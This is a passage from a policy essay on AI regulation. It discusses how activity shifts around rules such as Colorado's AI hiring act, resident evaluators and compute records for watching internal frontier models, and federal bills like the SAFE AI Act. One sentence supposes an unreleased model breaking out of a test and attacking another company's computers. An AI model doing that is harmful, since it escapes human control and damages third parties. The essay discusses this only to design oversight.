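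California takes a lighter approach to consumer arbitration, leaving cases in arbitration but requiring arbitration companies to publish data on each one, including the business's name, the type of dispute, who won, the award and the fees. Researchers have used the data to compare businesses that arbitrate often with those that rarely do. The data don't include the evidence or the arbitrator's reasoning, and when a case settles, the public usually learns only that it settled.

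Two more questions on the form would let researchers use these records to track disputes about AI separately from disputes decided with its help. One would be whether the claim concerned an AI system, and the other whether the arbitrator used one to help decide it. Adding the questions would take little work, but arbitrators would be reporting on themselves, and an arbitrator who had misused AI would have a reason to answer no.

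Public enforcement can also avoid an arbitration clause. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing explanation, though discrimination law still allows a suit over the rejection itself. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Seeing what companies use internally

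Kwon and Casper describe oversight of internal AI as circular, because a regulator needs information to know where to look but can get that information only by looking. Registers, incident reports and whistleblowers break this circle by supplying different information. The regulator learns which developers exist from a register and when something has gone wrong from an incident report, and a whistleblower can reveal what the company left out of both. California's and New York's frontier laws contain parts of this system, but they still rely on people inside the company to speak up.

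Resident inspectors would rely on them less. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft of the SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal or external deployment, so a developer could not avoid the test by keeping a model for its own staff.

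The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. This liability doesn't depend on release, so it could apply if an unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers.

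Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to check models. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Private auditors may be easier to recruit than government evaluators, but New York's hiring law shows the weakness of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes a less intrusive alternative to inspectors, in which developers would confidentially tell the government how far they have automated their own research, and the government could ask a court to halt internal use.

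None of these schemes has a record in AI showing whether it keeps developers from hiding their most powerful systems. The nuclear comparison helps with access but not with detection, because a developer can copy a model to another data centre, whereas a reactor can't be moved overnight. An evaluator who sees only the models a developer presents could miss one it runs elsewhere, so the evaluator would also need records of all the developer's large computing jobs. If those records showed that the developer used 100 units of computing power in a month and its declared models accounted for 70, the evaluator would know to ask about the other 30.

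Companies would have to trust resident evaluators with valuable secrets, and those evaluators might later work for a competitor. They might also grow too close to the staff they see every day. Rotating evaluators and limiting where they can work afterward would reduce both risks but make it harder to hire people with the right skills. Small companies might be unable to afford resident evaluators, which is a good reason to use them only at the few developers with the most powerful models.

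The draft's delayed start is another weakness. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, routine testing might begin in September 2028, and developers would have until then to rearrange their work. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. A developer could still move to a state with lighter rules, but it would have to meet the federal minimum there.

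### Measuring the shift as part of the rule

Legislators rarely know in advance which gap people will use. They can prepare by counting use in covered and uncovered channels before the rule starts, setting a date to count again, and giving a regulator the power to extend the rule to more channels. Congress had no such arrangement in 1995, and it took almost three years to respond when securities lawsuits moved to state courts.

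Colorado's act does only part of this. The attorney general must report to legislators each January from 2028, but that duty expires at the start of 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports. They will include the number of enforcement actions and of chances companies received to correct violations, but not how many employers use covered software or what employers use instead. The attorney general can clarify what "materially influence" means, but can't remove an exclusion the legislature wrote into the act.

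Some bills give the regulator less flexibility than they seem to. As summarized in July, before its sponsor revised it, the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending above which a developer has duties (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). Raising a threshold can only release developers from the law. If companies found ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, the official would need the power to lower the computing threshold.

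Colorado could study its duty to explain adverse hiring decisions by asking the main vendors of hiring software, before 1 January, for monthly counts from 2026. The counts would cover software that scores applicants and its most likely substitutes, such as searches of résumé banks and tools that only summarise. The state would collect the same counts for similar employers in places without such a law, excluding neighbouring states because Colorado employers might move jobs there.

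After two years the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Uses per 1,000 jobs | Colorado, 2026 | Colorado, 2028 | Comparison states, 2026 | Comparison states, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that the act covers | 800 | 600 | 800 | 840 |
| Substitutes outside the act | 100 | 260 | 100 | 160 |

Covered scoring fell by 200 in Colorado and rose by 40 in the comparison states, so the act's estimated effect is a fall of 240. Use of the substitutes rose by 160 in Colorado and 60 in the comparison states, so the act's estimated effect on them is a rise of 100. The leakage rate is 100 ÷ 240, or about 42 percent. Without the comparison states, the estimate would have been 160 ÷ 200, or 80 percent.

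The state would also need to know whether the substitutes treat people worse. Researchers could run the same fictitious résumés through both kinds of software and compare the results for men and women or for different age groups. Vendor counts would miss recruiters who use chatbots on their own phones, so the study would also need an anonymous survey of recruiters, with a first round before the act takes effect.

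The act should state in advance what the review's findings would trigger. For example, if leakage exceeded 25 percent and the substitutes had worse results, the attorney general would have to propose an extension within six months. Otherwise each side could wait for the figures and then argue about what counts as a large shift. The same review should also be able to lead to a narrower rule if a duty proved expensive and had little effect.

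Getting the data may be the hardest part. Colorado's act makes companies keep three years of records to show that they complied, but it applies only to covered software and to decisions from January 2027. To detect a shift, the state would also need records of the substitutes for that software, and it has no similar right to those. Vendors may object that monthly counts reveal their market share, but a university could collect the figures and publish only totals. A sample of employers would be enough, so most small firms would have no paperwork.

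### When a narrow rule is better

A broad rule leaves fewer uncovered channels to move to, but a regulator with a small staff may not be able to enforce it. Suppose a broad rule covers 1,000 uses of AI, and 30 percent of users comply because inspections are rare, so the rule protects people in 300 cases. Suppose a narrow rule covers only the 400 riskiest uses, but the regulator can check them properly and 90 percent of users comply. The narrow rule then protects people in 360 cases.

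The narrow rule keeps its advantage only if few users leave it. If a share *m* leaves, the rule protects people in 360 × (1 − *m*) cases, which falls below 300 once *m* exceeds one sixth. This calculation assumes that every protected case matters equally and that nobody leaves the broad rule. If the narrow rule covers the worst harms, it can lose more than one sixth of its users and still do more good than the broad rule, unless the most dangerous users are the ones who leave.

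Colorado's choice is harder to classify. Its new act has a broad trigger, lighter duties than the law it replaced, and less than half of one extra employee to enforce it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ZwillGen, and each affected person can count as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to explain 500 rejections could in theory owe $10 million. But the attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that expects a warning before any penalty may find it cheaper to wait for the warning than to comply or move.
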